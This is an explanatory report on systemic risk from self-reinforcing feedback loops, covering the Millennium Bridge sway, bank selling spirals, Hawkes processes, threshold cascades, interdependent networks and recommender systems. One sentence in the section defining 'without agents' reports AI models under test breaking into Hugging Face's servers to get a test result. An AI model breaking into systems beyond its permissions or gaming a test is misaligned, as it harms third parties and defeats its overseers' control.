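# Systemic Risk from Feedback Loops in Information Systems Without a Deliberate Actor

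## Systemic risk, feedback loops and the meaning of "without agents"

A music service recommends a song because many people play it, and more people play it because the service recommends it. The play count, which the recommendations helped raise, then feeds into the next round of recommendations. Similar loops occur in social media feeds, financial markets, the computing services behind websites and payments, and the pipelines companies use to train artificial intelligence (AI) models. The song example is harmless, but researchers in finance, engineering and AI governance worry about similar loops with more at stake, and about whether one could cause damage on a very large scale without anyone intending it.

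A self-reinforcing loop is a chain of effects in which a change returns to its starting point and adds to itself. Engineers call this positive feedback even when the result is bad, as when a fall in prices makes people sell, which makes prices fall further. A brake, or negative feedback, is anything that weakens a loop as it grows. The song has several brakes, since listeners tire of it, some skip it, and the service eventually runs out of people who have not heard it. Nearly every real loop has brakes somewhere, so the important questions are how strong the loop is relative to them (simple formulas exist for this) and how much damage it does before they slow it.

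A cascade is a spread of failures or actions in which each makes the next more likely. When one line in an electricity grid fails, its load moves to neighbouring lines, which then run closer to their limits and become more likely to fail. A cascade can happen without a feedback loop, as when a row of dominoes falls. The grid cascade is driven by a loop, because each failure leaves fewer lines to carry the load, and the extra load on those lines makes further failures more likely.

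Systemic risk is the risk that a disturbance spreads through the links of a system until the whole system, rather than one part, stops working. Whether a risk is systemic therefore depends a good deal on where one draws the system's boundary. Schweitzer (2026) observes in *Resilience* that drawing such boundaries usually produces systems made of other systems. A bank is a whole to its branch managers and a part to the central bank, so a claim of systemic risk means little unless the system is specified. Regulators of finance and of AI have written their own legal definitions, which differ.

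### Shocks from outside and risks from within

*Endogenous Risk* (Danielsson and Shin, 2002) uses a footbridge to explain the difference between exogenous and endogenous shocks. Exogenous shocks come from outside a system, as when an earthquake hits a city, while endogenous shocks are generated and amplified by the system itself.

On 10 June 2000 the Queen opened the Millennium Bridge, a 325-metre footbridge over the Thames in London. Thousands of people walked onto it, and within moments it swayed sideways so violently that some of them clung to the rails. It then stayed shut for more than 18 months. The bridge could easily carry the crowd's weight, but it swayed because of the much smaller sideways force of their footsteps. Someone walking at a normal pace produces an up-and-down force of about 250 newtons twice a second. Their left and right feet also push in opposite sideways directions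 with a force of about 25 newtons, completing one cycle a second. When engineers later shook the bridge with machines, they found that sideways vibration at exactly that rate set off the same sway.

If a thousand people step independently, their sideways pushes largely cancel, and there is almost no chance that they will all fall into step by luck. Danielsson and Shin presume that the designers left the effect out for this reason. But people on a moving deck do not step independently. When the deck shifts, they all adjust their stance at the same moment, which pushes it further and makes them adjust again. A gust of wind can start the sway, which keeps growing long after the gust has passed. In tests after the closure, the movement grew only slightly with each added walker up to 156, then rose sharply when ten more joined.

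Part of this account now looks wrong. Belykh, Bocian and colleagues (2021), in *Emergence of the London Millennium Bridge instability without synchronisation*, reviewed the observations, experiments and models, and argue that walking in step was a consequence of the sway, not its cause. On their account, people who step at random still feed energy into the bridge on average, an effect called negative damping (ordinary damping drains energy out of a motion). The University of Bristol's *The London Millennium Bridge wobble finally explained* says the pedestrians were trying not to fall over, and adds that many other bridges have swayed under crowds with little or no evidence that people stepped together. The risk still arises inside the system, as Danielsson and Shin argued. If anything, the bridge is now a better example, since the loop needs even less coordination than they thought.

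A feedback loop is dangerous only if the reactions add to the change that provoked them and enough people react in the same direction at about the same time. Danielsson and Shin's account of endogenous risk is a little too broad because it requires only that individuals react to their environment and that their actions also affect it. A shopper who buys less coffee when the price goes up meets both conditions, but her reaction pushes the price back down. Danielsson and Shin come close to this narrower view when they say they expect little or no feedback from trading to prices where active traders hold diverse positions.

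The distinction matters in practice, as they show by comparing roulette with poker. No bet at roulette changes where the ball lands, so an observer can work out the odds from past spins. The outcome at poker depends on what the other players do, which makes past hands a weaker guide. Schweitzer makes much the same point about earthquakes and power grids. A collapsing town does not alter the chance of the next earthquake, so insurers can estimate how often large ones strike a region. But a power grid or banking system in trouble creates the conditions for its own failure, and understanding how that failure develops requires a model of the individual parts and the links between them.

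Danielsson and Shin go further and argue that endogenous risk does the most damage in financial markets. Their evidence is three episodes between 1987 and 1998 that they chose for being dramatic, so the claim is plausible for market crises but has little support beyond them. The two kinds of risk usually occur together. An external shock comes first, a feedback loop amplifies it, and the question is how much of the final damage the shock would have caused alone.

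Schweitzer uses "systemic risk" more broadly here than the definition given earlier, applying it to any shock that can affect an entire system, including an earthquake. Under the narrower definition, an earthquake that flattens every house in a town is not a case of systemic risk, because the damage did not spread from house to house. A small tremor that trips one power line would qualify if the failure spread through the grid and caused a national blackout.

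### Four readings of "without agents"

An agent is a person, organisation or machine that chooses actions in order to bring about an outcome. (Scientists who study complex systems use the word much more loosely, for any interacting element.) People and programs take part in all the loops described so far, so "without agents" cannot mean that nobody is there. It can mean any of these:

1. There is no attacker. Nobody sabotages the system or sets out to exploit it.
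2. No AI system involved is pursuing a goal of its own.
3. No participant intends the overall result, although each may have purposes of their own.
4. There is no decision-maker in the loop at all, and every step runs automatically.

In what follows, "without agents" mainly means that no participant intends the overall result. In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, in pursuit of a test result (OpenAI, 2026). That break-in falls outside the subject because goal-directed systems carried it out.

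Banks provide a clear example of systemic risk without a deliberate actor. Many use a value-at-risk model, a program that estimates how much a portfolio could lose on a single bad day. When the estimate gets too large, a careful bank sells. But many banks hold similar investments and run similar models, so in a falling market they sell the same things at the same time. The price drops, the estimates of possible loss rise, and the banks sell again. Each bank acts prudently, but an action that strengthens one may weaken the others, and together their sales cause a crash. VoxEU's *Modelling financial turmoil through endogenous risk* says that relying on such prudence rests on a fallacy of composition, the belief that whatever makes each institution sound must make the system sound.

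Intending a result is different from knowing about it. Danielsson and Shin remark that front-line traders and the financial press were already familiar with the idea that market distress feeds on itself. A trader who knows this and sells anyway still does not intend the crash, and could not prevent it by not selling. A company that runs the whole loop on its own machines, sees the harm and could switch the loop off is a doubtful case of harm without agents, because it controls the loop although nobody there intends the harm. Recommender systems, the software that picks what each user sees, raise this difficulty more than markets do, because one firm owns the software.

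Under the strictest reading, no decision-maker is part of the loop, and the later cases can be graded by how closely they fit this. The song fits poorly, since a listener can always choose something else. The banks fit partly, and more closely the more they leave the selling to software. An electricity grid in which automatic switches disconnect overloaded lines fits almost completely. The footbridge is harder to grade because people closed the loop, but they did so by keeping their balance, which is hardly a decision.

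The grade matters because a person in the loop may notice what is happening and slow or stop the loop by refusing to take the next step. It is less clear how reliable this safeguard is, since everyone in the crowd on the bridge was behaving sensibly. Schweitzer also notes that complex collective dynamics do not require complex agents.

### Misuse, accident and structure

Writers on AI risk have long sorted the dangers by who or what is to blame. Misuse covers people who use AI unethically, most clearly when they intend harm, as with faked videos for political disruption. Accidents are harms from AI systems that behave in unintended ways, such as a self-driving car that misreads the road. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, object that both categories cover only the last step in a chain of causes, either the person who misused the technology or the system that failed.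 They propose a third, structural perspective, which covers how a technology changes the environment and incentives people act under, and how those incentives in turn shape the technology.

Their test is to imagine one agent behaving differently. In a case of misuse, changing the malicious person's motives or access would remove much of the danger. In an accident, a more careful engineer would do the same. In a structural case, the level of risk stays about the same. They compare it to an avalanche, where asking why the slope became so steep may be more useful than asking what set it off.

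One of their examples is the railways of 1914. On a prominent interpretation, interlocking timetables forced governments into fast, all-or-nothing decisions about mobilising their armies, and so contributed to a war that many of them entered defensively. Zwetsloot and Dafoe acknowledge that historians still argue over how much the railways mattered, so the case illustrates a structural cause more than it proves one. Their other example, a fatal crash involving a self-driving Uber car in early 2018, is better documented. Commentators at first blamed the car's vision system, but investigators later found that it had detected the victim early enough to brake. Engineers had switched off the emergency braking because they feared that an oversensitive system would make the car look bad beside its competitors. They were also under pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking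 of cutting the unit. Market and career pressures had therefore contributed to what looked like a technical accident.

Harm from feedback loops only partly overlaps with the structural category. Zwetsloot and Dafoe want historians and social scientists involved because they study how bad outcomes come about without anyone wanting them, which is close to the main reading of "without agents". But many structural causes are not loops. A rigid railway timetable, for example, is a standing constraint with no feedback. Conversely, servers that overload each other because of a software fault form a loop, but the older scheme would count this as an accident.

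These categories are not sharply defined. The forum post *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* warns that if "structural risk" means risks in which structural causes are especially important, its boundaries will be vague. It links the discussion to Andrew Critch's idea of a "robust agent-agnostic process", roughly one that continues regardless of which agents carry it out. The terms also have different implications for blame. In the comments on *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah says that for a technology somebody has deployed, "accident" tends to ascribe blame, as when people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and blame Boeing for them. "Structural" suggests to him that no specific person or organisation was in the wrong. Another commenter describes harms between accident and misuse that are negligent but unintended,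 so somebody may still have been responsible for preventing a harm that nobody intended.

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) uses "systemic" in yet another way. It divides AI risks into misuse, misalignment (systems that pursue goals their makers did not want) and systemic risks, which emerge from the way AI fits into society and which "no single actor intended". The lack of intent matches this report's focus on risks without a deliberate actor. However, the systemic risks it lists range from mass unemployment and the concentration of power to failures that cascade through infrastructure, and only the cascades clearly involve a disturbance that spreads until a system stops working. The others are slow changes, and a society could keep functioning throughout them.

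### Systemic failure and global catastrophe

"Systemic" describes how much of a system a failure affects, not how many people it hurts. When the Millennium Bridge swayed, the whole bridge closed, but people suffered nothing worse than nausea. A rough and widely used threshold for catastrophe comes from Bostrom and Cirkovic (2008), in *Global Catastrophic Risks*. They don't count an event that kills 10,000 people or does 10 billion dollars of damage, such as a major earthquake, as a global catastrophe, but they do count one that kills 10 million people or does 10 trillion dollars of damage, even if some region escapes unharmed. They deliberately leave the term vague between these points. Baum (2009), in a review of the book, puts the threshold at roughly 10 million deaths or 10 trillion dollars of damage, which is convenient but firmer than the original.

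The "or" in that definition matters for information systems because a financial collapse could meet the threshold through economic loss alone. But a fall in share prices is not the same as economic damage, because much of the lost value exists on paper and may return within months. A market can therefore lose an enormous sum in an afternoon without causing anything near the kind of loss that Bostrom and Cirkovic compare with 10 million deaths.

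Grey and Segerie instead call a risk catastrophic when the number of people affected approaches 10% of the world's population, spread over a wide area, and humanity could still recover. That is about 800 million people, far more than 10 million, but they need only be affected, not killed. Taken literally, the definition might include a long outage of one very popular online service. This is surely not what they mean, since their historical examples are the Black Death and the 1918 influenza. The death toll is more useful for comparing loops.

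Bostrom and Cirkovic's list of past events that killed more than 10 million people, which they call very partial, includes wars, famines, plagues and tyrannies, but no failure of an information system. Such a failure kills few people directly. They also point out, though, that in many kinds of disaster much of the damage comes from second-order effects on social order. An information loop that ended in mass death would most likely do so through such effects, as people responded to systems they rely on failing or giving them false information.

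## When a feedback loop runs away and when it settles

The strength of a self-reinforcing loop is its gain: how large a change is after one trip round the loop, divided by how large it was before. Take the recommended song again, and suppose word of mouth brings it 100 plays a week. Each play this week also makes the service recommend the song a little more, which causes another g plays next week. If x(t) is the number of plays in week t and s is the steady 100, then

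x(t+1) = g·x(t) + s

At a gain of 0.5, the song climbs to 200 plays a week and stays there, because the loop produces half of those plays and word of mouth supplies the other 100. For any gain g between 0 and 1, weekly plays x settle where x = gx + s, with s as the steady input from word of mouth. This gives x = s/(1−g), so the loop multiplies the steady input by 1/(1−g).

| Gain | Steady input multiplied by | Weeks until half of a one-off boost has faded |
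|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 7 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 69 |

A self-reinforcing loop can still settle if its gain is below 1, but the multiplier rises steeply as the gain approaches 1. Raising the gain from 0.5 to 0.6 increases the multiplier from 2 to 2.5, while raising it from 0.9 to 0.99 increases the multiplier from 10 to 100. Disturbances also take much longer to fade near 1, which is why some researchers treat slow recovery as an early warning that a system is close to breaking down. A loop that acts as a brake has a negative gain. At a gain of −0.5, a steady push of 100 ends up as only 67.

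At a gain of exactly 1, the song adds 100 plays every week forever. At 1.1, the formula gives about 141,000 plays a week after one year, 20 million after two and 400 billion after four, or roughly 50 for every person alive. Long before then, the service runs out of new listeners and the gain falls, so a formula with a constant g no longer applies. A gain above 1 means that a small input will grow, but where the growth stops depends on limits that the formula leaves out.

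### Events that trigger further events

Many loops consist of separate events, such as posts, trades or breakdowns, and the standard model for these is the Hawkes process, which Alan Hawkes introduced in 1971. Events arrive at random at some background rate, and each one temporarily raises the rate of further events. An earthquake does this when it sets off aftershocks, and seismologists took up the model early. Laub, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Hawkes Models And Their Applications*, write the rate at time t as

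λ(t) = λ + Σ μ(t − Tᵢ)

where λ on the right is the background rate, the Tᵢ are the times of past events, and μ is the boost that each of them still gives. Adding up the whole boost from one event gives the branching ratio n, the average number of further events that one event directly triggers. In one of their simulations the background rate is one event every two units of time, and the boost starts at 1 and shrinks as exp(−2t). The total boost is then 1/2, so n is 0.5, and the long-run rate is 0.5/(1−0.5), or one event per unit of time. Half of these events come from the background and half from the loop.

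*A Tutorial on Hawkes Processes for Events in Social Media* (Rizoiu, Lee and colleagues, 2017) derives the average size of a cluster by counting generations. One original tweet directly causes n retweets on average, those cause n² more, and so on. If n is below 1, the sum 1 + n + n² + … is 1/(1−n), which is 10 when n is 0.9. This is the same multiplier as before because a steady input to a loop builds up through the same series. *Hawkes Processes* (2015) adds that n is also the share of events that earlier events triggered. At 0.9, an average cluster has one event from outside and nine descendants. The branching ratio, n, therefore quantifies the distinction between shocks from outside a system and risks from within it, and researchers have tried to measure it in financial markets.

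Cluster sizes vary widely around the average, however. *Large deviations of Poisson cluster processes* (2007) treats a cluster as a family tree in which each event has a Poisson-distributed number of children with mean n. When n is 0.9, 41% of clusters contain only the first event, while between 1% and 2% contain more than 100. A long burst is therefore weak evidence that a loop has run away.

A burst can die out even in an unstable system. Rizoiu and colleagues describe the number of events in each cluster as unbounded when n is above 1, which is too strong. At n = 1.5, about 22% of first events trigger nothing, and 42% of clusters eventually die out. The others would grow without limit if nothing else changed. Someone who saw only two or three small bursts in such a system might reasonably, but wrongly, conclude that it was stable.

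The branching ratio also doesn't measure speed, so two loops with the same ratio can run at very different speeds. Laub and colleagues cite seismologists who found that aftershocks of large earthquakes can continue for ten years or more, whereas programs can react to each other in a fraction of a second. Where the main check on a loop is a person who notices the trouble and steps in, speed may matter more than the branching ratio.

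### Thresholds and rare cascades

In a Hawkes process, each event separately raises the chance of further events. But people often wait until enough others have acted, so one more example may have no effect. *A simple model of global cascades on random networks* (Watts, 2002) models this behaviour. Each person watches k others, their neighbours, and switches on permanently when the fraction of neighbours already on reaches a personal threshold. Switching on could mean buying a product or joining a riot, and Watts suggests that breakdowns in engineered networks belong to the same broad class.

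A person with k neighbours is vulnerable if one active neighbour is enough to activate them, which requires a threshold of at most 1/k. Suppose everyone has a threshold of 0.18. Someone with five neighbours is vulnerable, because one active neighbour is 20% of the total. With six neighbours, one is only about 17%, so that person stays inactive until a second neighbour becomes active. In this model, people with more neighbours are harder to activate.

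If one person in a huge network switches on at random, a cascade can spread only through vulnerable people at first, since nobody nearby will have two active neighbours. Watts's condition for a global cascade, meaning one that reaches a sizeable fraction of even an infinitely large network, is

(1/z) · Σ k(k−1) · p(k) · ρ(k) > 1

Here z is the average number of neighbours, p(k) is the share of people who have k neighbours, and ρ(k) is the chance that a person with k neighbours is vulnerable. The factor k appears because well-connected people have more links leading to them, and the factor k−1 appears because a newly active person can pass the change on to every neighbour except the one it came from. *Interplay Between Network Heterogeneity and Activation Thresholds in Global Cascades* (Meador-Woodruff and Ghoshal, 2026) calls the left-hand side a mean reproduction number. It is a branching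 ratio that counts only vulnerable people.

With a threshold of 0.18 and links placed at random, the left-hand side is 1.73 when people have four neighbours on average, so a global cascade is possible. At six neighbours it is 0.91, and the theory predicts none. With fewer than one neighbour on average, the network falls into small fragments and a cascade cannot spread far. Global cascades therefore need a moderate average number of neighbours, from about 1 to about 5.8 in this example. Epidemics are different, since one infected contact can pass on a disease no matter how many healthy contacts a person has. According to *Epidemic processes in complex networks* (2014), which considers similar networks, a disease spreads widely when its transmission rate is above one divided by the average number of contacts, while a threshold cascade needs thresholds below that number.

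The most worrying behaviour occurs near the upper end of the range, where most people have too many neighbours for one active neighbour to sway them, so nearly every shock dies at once. But a thin web of vulnerable people still runs through the network. If a shock touches it, the whole web switches on, and the resistant people then have several active neighbours and follow. In one set of 1,000 trials, with an average of 6.14 neighbours, Watts recorded a single global cascade, which took in essentially the whole network. It began with one person switching on, as in all the other trials, and only that person's position was different. An engineer who had watched the first few hundred shocks fade would have had no reason to expect it.

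That cascade occurred slightly outside the range that the formula gives. The formula assumes an infinite network, and Watts's simulations used finite ones. *A Dynamic Model of Cascades on Random Networks with a Threshold Rule* (2009) found global cascades in simulated networks well inside the region that should be safe according to the formula, and attributes them to cascades jumping from one cluster of vulnerable people to another. A value just below 1 is therefore weak evidence that a real network is safe. Meador-Woodruff and Ghoshal point out that a value above 1 means a global cascade is possible, but doesn't show how likely one is or how large it would be.

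Watts also admitted that he lacked the data to tell which real systems behave like this. Near the lower end of the range, his model produces cascades of every size, mostly small ones. Near the upper end, it produces tiny cascades and, very rarely, an enormous one, so a system there would have almost no history of medium-sized failures to warn people of larger ones.

### Tipping points and hysteresis

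A tipping point is the level at which a small further change moves a system into a different lasting state. Suppose a town's online forum has 200 regulars who log in every evening whatever happens, and another 300 members who log in only if at least 400 people were there the evening before. Together they make 500 visitors, which is enough to keep the 300 coming back.

Now suppose the regulars slowly drift away. When 100 are left, attendance is 400, just enough to keep the other 300 coming. Then one more regular leaves and attendance drops to 399. The 300 stay away the next evening, which leaves 99 people, 301 fewer than before that regular left.

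Getting that regular back does not bring back the others, since 100 people are too few to attract them. Even if the forum returns to its original 200 regulars, attendance stays at 200. The rest come back only when there are 400 regulars, although as few as 100 were enough to keep them. This is hysteresis, which means that undoing the cause does not undo the effect. With 100 to 399 regulars, the forum can be either busy or quiet, depending on its past.

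A temporary shock can do lasting damage for the same reason. Suppose the forum has 200 regulars and 500 visitors, and a fault keeps 150 of them out for one evening. The next evening only the regulars turn up, and attendance stays at 200 even after engineers fix the fault. Computing services can get stuck in much the same way when failed requests make users and programs try again. A temporary push can also repair the damage. If a popular event brings an extra 200 people to the quiet forum for one evening, attendance reaches 400 and the others return. Schweitzer makes the general point that positive feedback can speed up recovery, once the trend turns upward, just as it speeds up a breakdown. He adds that recovery is usually slow and costly because the failed state tends to be stable. He supports this with a handful of political and economic examples, so it is better treated as a common pattern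 than as a law.

The forum tips so sharply because the 300 all have the same threshold. If their thresholds were instead spread evenly from 100 to 700, ten extra visitors one evening would bring in about five more the next, a gain of 0.5. With 200 regulars, the forum would have 300 visitors, and losing one regular would reduce the total by two, consistent with the formula 1/(1−g). The forum would have no tipping point and no hysteresis. Differences between people can thus dampen a feedback loop. Schweitzer presents a model in which fewer agents fail when they are varied than when they are similar, because the sturdy ones do not pass the failure on.

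Watts found the opposite, that global cascades occurred under a wider range of conditions when thresholds were more varied. The two results are compatible because the effect of variety depends on how many people are close to their threshold at the system's current level. In the forum, everyone is close to their threshold at 400, so variety moves most people's thresholds away from that level. Watts's cascades start from almost nothing, where variety creates people with thresholds near zero who respond to the first signal. Similarly, in Meador-Woodruff and Ghoshal's calculations, the number of people with very low thresholds matters more than how varied thresholds are overall, and if there are enough such people, adding connections no longer makes the network safe.

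### Networks that depend on each other

Power stations need communication networks to control them, and those networks need electricity. Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues (2009), in *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks*, modelled such a pair as two networks with randomly placed links. Every node, such as a power station or a computer, has one partner in the other network and fails if that partner fails. A node also fails if it loses its connection to the largest surviving piece of its own network.

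A failure then spreads back and forth between A and B. Some nodes in A fail at random, and their partners in B stop too. The losses break A into pieces, and all nodes outside the largest piece stop, along with their partners in B. This breaks up B, which stops more nodes in A. The process ends when no more nodes stop or none are left.

A single random network with an average of k links per node holds together as long as more than 1/k of its nodes survive the initial failure. For the interdependent pair, Buldyrev and colleagues calculated that about 2.46/k must survive. With four links per node, a single network can lose up to 75% of its nodes before it falls apart, while the pair collapses after losing about 39%.

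The pair also collapses more abruptly than a single network. As a single network approaches its limit, its largest piece shrinks smoothly towards nothing, so the damage gets visibly worse. The pair still has about 31% of its nodes working just before the limit and none just after. With four links per node, the equations give 37% still working after an initial loss of 38%, and none after an initial loss of 40%. *Cascading Failures in Complex Networks* (2020), a review, treats this abrupt collapse as the distinguishing feature of interdependent systems.

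The equations also show how the failure would unfold stage by stage. After the initial loss of 40%, the share of nodes still working falls to 53%, then 43%, 39%, 36% and 34%. The losses get smaller at each stage, down to about 1.4 percentage points, and an operator watching the middle stages could easily believe that the system was settling. Then the losses grow again. The share falls from 22% to 18% to 11%, and it reaches zero at the fifteenth stage.

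Hubs, nodes with a great many links, make a single network sturdier against random failures. They lose this value when two networks depend on each other, because a hub may rely on a poorly connected node in the other network that fails early. Buldyrev and colleagues found that, for the same average number of links, paired networks with a few large hubs and many sparsely linked nodes were more fragile than those with more evenly distributed links.

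The model is harsh because it assumes that each node fails the moment its partner does, with no backup battery, and that nobody repairs anything or reroutes supplies. *Reducing Cascading Failure Risk by Increasing Infrastructure Network Interdependence* argues that more dependence between networks can make cascades less likely. This is plausible, since a communication link can also help operators contain a failure. The study compared Watts's threshold rule with a model of power flow based on Poland's grid, using five network structures. The structures ranked in nearly the same order under both models, but the models differed in how failures grew as the initial damage increased. The finding that interdependence can greatly reduce the amount of damage needed to cause collapse should therefore be taken seriously, but the 39% figure comes from one idealised model and should not be applied to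 any real grid.

### Why runaway growth need not do great harm

A gain above 1 means that something grows, but the harm depends on what is growing and how much room it has to grow. Suppose a joke spreads through a population that mixes at random, and each person who hears it early on tells it to an average of 1.5 people who haven't heard it. Once a third of the population knows the joke, a third of the tellings reach people who already know it, and the effective gain falls to 1. The spread then slows, and the joke eventually reaches about 58% of the population without hurting anyone. A loop with a gain of 0.9 always dies out, but it would be far worse than the joke if each event cut the power to a hospital. Comparing the harm from two loops therefore requires knowing the total number of events and the damage from each, as well as the gain.

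People and organisations also change their behaviour while a loop is running. Schweitzer notes that repeated alarming messages lose their effect, which weakens any loop that runs on alarm but also makes real warnings less effective. In supply networks, firms can switch away from failing suppliers. Banks with enough capital can absorb a loss instead of passing it on, and Schweitzer credits such banks with halting chains of bankruptcies.

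Adaptation may also raise the gain. Bouchaud's *The Self-Organized Criticality Paradigm in Economics and Finance* describes systems that drive themselves towards the edge of instability, where a trivial disturbance can cause a very large disruption. It offers this as a possible explanation for large swings in markets and the wider economy, and argues that the pursuit of efficiency may be incompatible with resilience. A company that cuts spare capacity because it has not needed it lately would be an example. Each quiet year makes the spare capacity look more wasteful, so a long calm may raise the gain. How often this happens is an open question, but the possibility is a good reason not to treat a gain measured last year as fixed.

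Measuring the gain of a social system is hard. Rizoiu and colleagues note that a program fitting a Hawkes process may converge on the wrong values, and that events from before the records began may have caused some of those in the data. Much of the spread is also invisible, since people pass things on in conversation or by email. A burst of posts may also come from people reacting separately to the same news. A model with a constant background rate will tend to count such a burst as self-excitation and overestimate the branching ratio. Laub and colleagues describe versions in which the background rate varies, but someone still has to decide how much of the variation came from outside.

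These errors matter most when the gain is near 1. An estimate of 0.95 that could be off by 0.04 either way covers multipliers from 11 to 100. Waiting for more data is of limited help. Suppose two songs each get 100 plays a week from word of mouth, on top of those the loop generates, and one has a gain of 0.99 and the other 1.01. After ten weeks they have 956 and 1,046 plays a week, a gap that a rainy weekend could cause. The first will level off at 10,000 plays a week, while the second will keep growing until it runs out of listeners.

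## Recommender systems that learn from the people they influence

A recommender system forms a feedback loop with each person who uses it, as well as larger loops that pass through thousands of people, like the one behind the recommended song. It shows a person a few items, records which ones they click, retrains on those clicks and shows a new selection. If watching recommended cookery videos makes somebody fonder of cookery, the system is measuring a taste that it helped to create. This contradicts developers' common assumption that a system's predictions don't affect what it predicts.

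Recommender systems can create feedback loops because exposure may change users' tastes, or because the training data may become lopsided when people can click only on what they see. Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019), in *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, concentrate on tastes. They use "echo chamber" for the strengthening or weakening of an interest through repeated exposure, and "filter bubble" for the limited selection that the system shows. Separating the two lets them ask whether a person's interests would drift even if the system showed the same thing every time.

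### When interest runs away

In their model, a number μ represents the user's interest in an item. It is large and positive if the user is keen, and large and negative if the user dislikes the item. Interest is weakly degenerate if it is certain to exceed any given distance from its starting point, even if it keeps coming back. It is strongly degenerate if it is also certain to eventually stay beyond any given distance.

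The first theorem concerns a single item shown repeatedly. Suppose that at or above some level of interest, the next showing always has some chance of raising interest, and that at or below the same level, it always has some chance of lowering it. Then, given a technical condition about continuity, interest is weakly degenerate. These conditions can hold without any feedback. Someone whose interest rises or falls by 0.01 on each toss of a coin meets them, and that person's interest is weakly degenerate because a random walk that goes on forever passes every limit. Yet after 10,000 tosses, it would typically have moved by only about 1. Weak degeneracy is therefore poor evidence of a self-reinforcing loop.

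The second theorem does involve a loop. It also assumes that steps have a maximum size and that, once interest is extreme enough, the average step makes it more extreme by at least a fixed amount. Strong likes and dislikes therefore both grow stronger on average. Interest then goes towards plus or minus infinity and does not return, which is strong degeneracy.

The simplest example has no randomness:

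μ(t+1) = (1+k)·μ(t) + b

This is the formula for the recommended song again, with a gain of 1+k and a steady push of b. With b = 0 and a starting interest of 1, interest after 100 showings is 1.05¹⁰⁰ (about 131) if k is 0.05, and 0.95¹⁰⁰ (about 0.006) if k is −0.05. Interest settles when k is between −2 and 0, and almost always grows exponentially when k is above 0. Whether the user ends up obsessed or indifferent thus depends on the sign of k, which Jiang and colleagues did not measure in any real person.

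The significance of an interest of 131 depends on how interest affects behaviour. In the simulations that Jiang and colleagues ran, a user with interest μ clicks with probability 1/(1+e^−μ), which is 73% when interest is 1 and 99.3% when it is 5. Raising interest from 5 to 131, or even without limit, therefore increases the chance of a click by less than one percentage point.

### How the choice of algorithm changes the speed

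Their main simulation has one user and a pool of 100 items, of which the recommender shows five at each of 5,000 steps. A click changes the user's interest in an item by an amount δ, and ignoring the item changes it by the same amount in the other direction. Each item has its own δ, never larger than 0.01. Averaged over 30 runs, the five algorithms drove interest away from its starting point in this order, fastest first:

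1. Optimal Oracle shows the five items with the highest δ, those whose clicks raise interest most.
2. Oracle shows the five items that interest the user most at that moment.
3. Thompson sampling draws a plausible click rate for each item, based on its record so far, and shows the items with the highest draws.
4. UCB (upper confidence bound) first shows items it has never shown, then favours those with a good record or a short one.
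5. Random picks any five.

No company could build the two oracles, because they need direct access to the user's mind, but their results indicate that perfect prediction would make this problem worse. All the algorithms except Random quickly narrowed to the five items with the strongest reinforcement. Random also caused drift, but it showed each item only about 250 times in the whole run, so interest in an item could move by at most about 2.5, compared with 50 for an item shown at every step.

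Jiang and colleagues drew δ from between −0.01 and 0.01, so for about half of the items a click lowers the user's interest. For these items, the average step moves interest back towards the middle, and the second theorem does not apply. Their statement that interest in every item goes to infinity therefore needs correcting, because the runaway comes from the items where a click raises interest.

They tested two remedies: exploration (showing some items partly at random) and a growing pool of items. A little randomness made the Oracle's drift worse, because it turned up items with a stronger δ that the fixed list of favourites had missed. Adding more slowed the drift. With a fixed pool and unlimited time, at least one item must come up infinitely often, but if the pool grows in proportion to time, the system can limit how often it shows each item. In runs of 10,000 steps, Random stopped degenerating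 when the pool grew with the square root of time, and UCB very nearly did. Thompson sampling needed five new items at every step to stop, and neither oracle stopped degenerating at any growth rate they tried.

A large video site's steady supply of new videos does not necessarily provide this remedy, because the model treats each item as independent of the others. Someone who watches a hundred different videos about the same conspiracy theory has seen a hundred new items, but each one has reinforced their interest in the theory. If "item" means a topic, which Jiang and colleagues allow, the pool grows far too slowly for the remedy to work.

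### The runaway depends on the assumed psychology

The second theorem is valid, but it assumes most of what worries people about recommender systems. Users' interests drift without limit in the model because exposure makes them more extreme, however extreme they already are. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that nobody observes interest directly and that a practical study would need a good proxy for it. They also hold that a recommender can only speed up or slow down a process that the user's psychology produces.

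A small change to that psychology prevents the runaway loop. Khritankov and Pilkevich (2021), in *Existence Conditions for Hidden Feedback Loops in Online Recommender Systems*, reran a similar model in which clicks always raise interest. Random noise in the user's interest did not stop the loop. But people also lose interest in things altogether, because they have had enough or find something else, and when the simulated users occasionally did this, interest reached a ceiling. With a plausible 1% chance of such a reset at each step, the paper's formula puts the ceiling on average interest at about 0.5. Without resets, interest in an item that the user always clicks would reach about 25 after 5,000 steps.

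Mollabagher and Naghizadeh (2025), in *The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users*, model a user whose opinion lies between −1 and 1. Each new opinion is a weighted average of the original opinion, the latest opinion and whatever the platform shows. If these weights are 0.3, 0.2 and 0.5, a user who starts at −1 and keeps clicking on content at +1 settles at 0.25, short of the extreme but on the other side of zero. In the same model, users who gradually stop clicking return to their original opinion, and those who click less only when they notice a drift can keep it within a chosen limit.

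In these models, users' tastes variously grow without limit, level off at a low ceiling or settle at a compromise, and nobody fitted any of the models to a real person's changing tastes. Data on real behaviour would help, but they are ambiguous too. Jiang and colleagues cite an analysis of the film-rating site MovieLens, which found that the range of films people were recommended and the range they engaged with both narrowed over time. The feedback loop could have caused this narrowing, or people could simply have been settling into their preferences.

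### Retraining on the system's own results

A feedback loop can also run through the training data, even when users' tastes stay fixed. Burghardt and Lerman (2021), in *Emergent Instabilities in Algorithmic Feedback Loops*, simulated 4,000 users with unchanging preferences among 200 items. The recommender offered each user one item at a time, recorded whether they took it, and retrained. When it always offered the item it predicted the user was most likely to take, the same item could be very popular in one run and unpopular in the next, because chance early results affected the data used to choose later offers. Offering some items at random made popularity more stable and the predictions more accurate. Every user eventually received an offer of every item, so chance affected items' popularity during the simulation but not their final totals. The effect might last on a real platform, where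 most items never reach most users.

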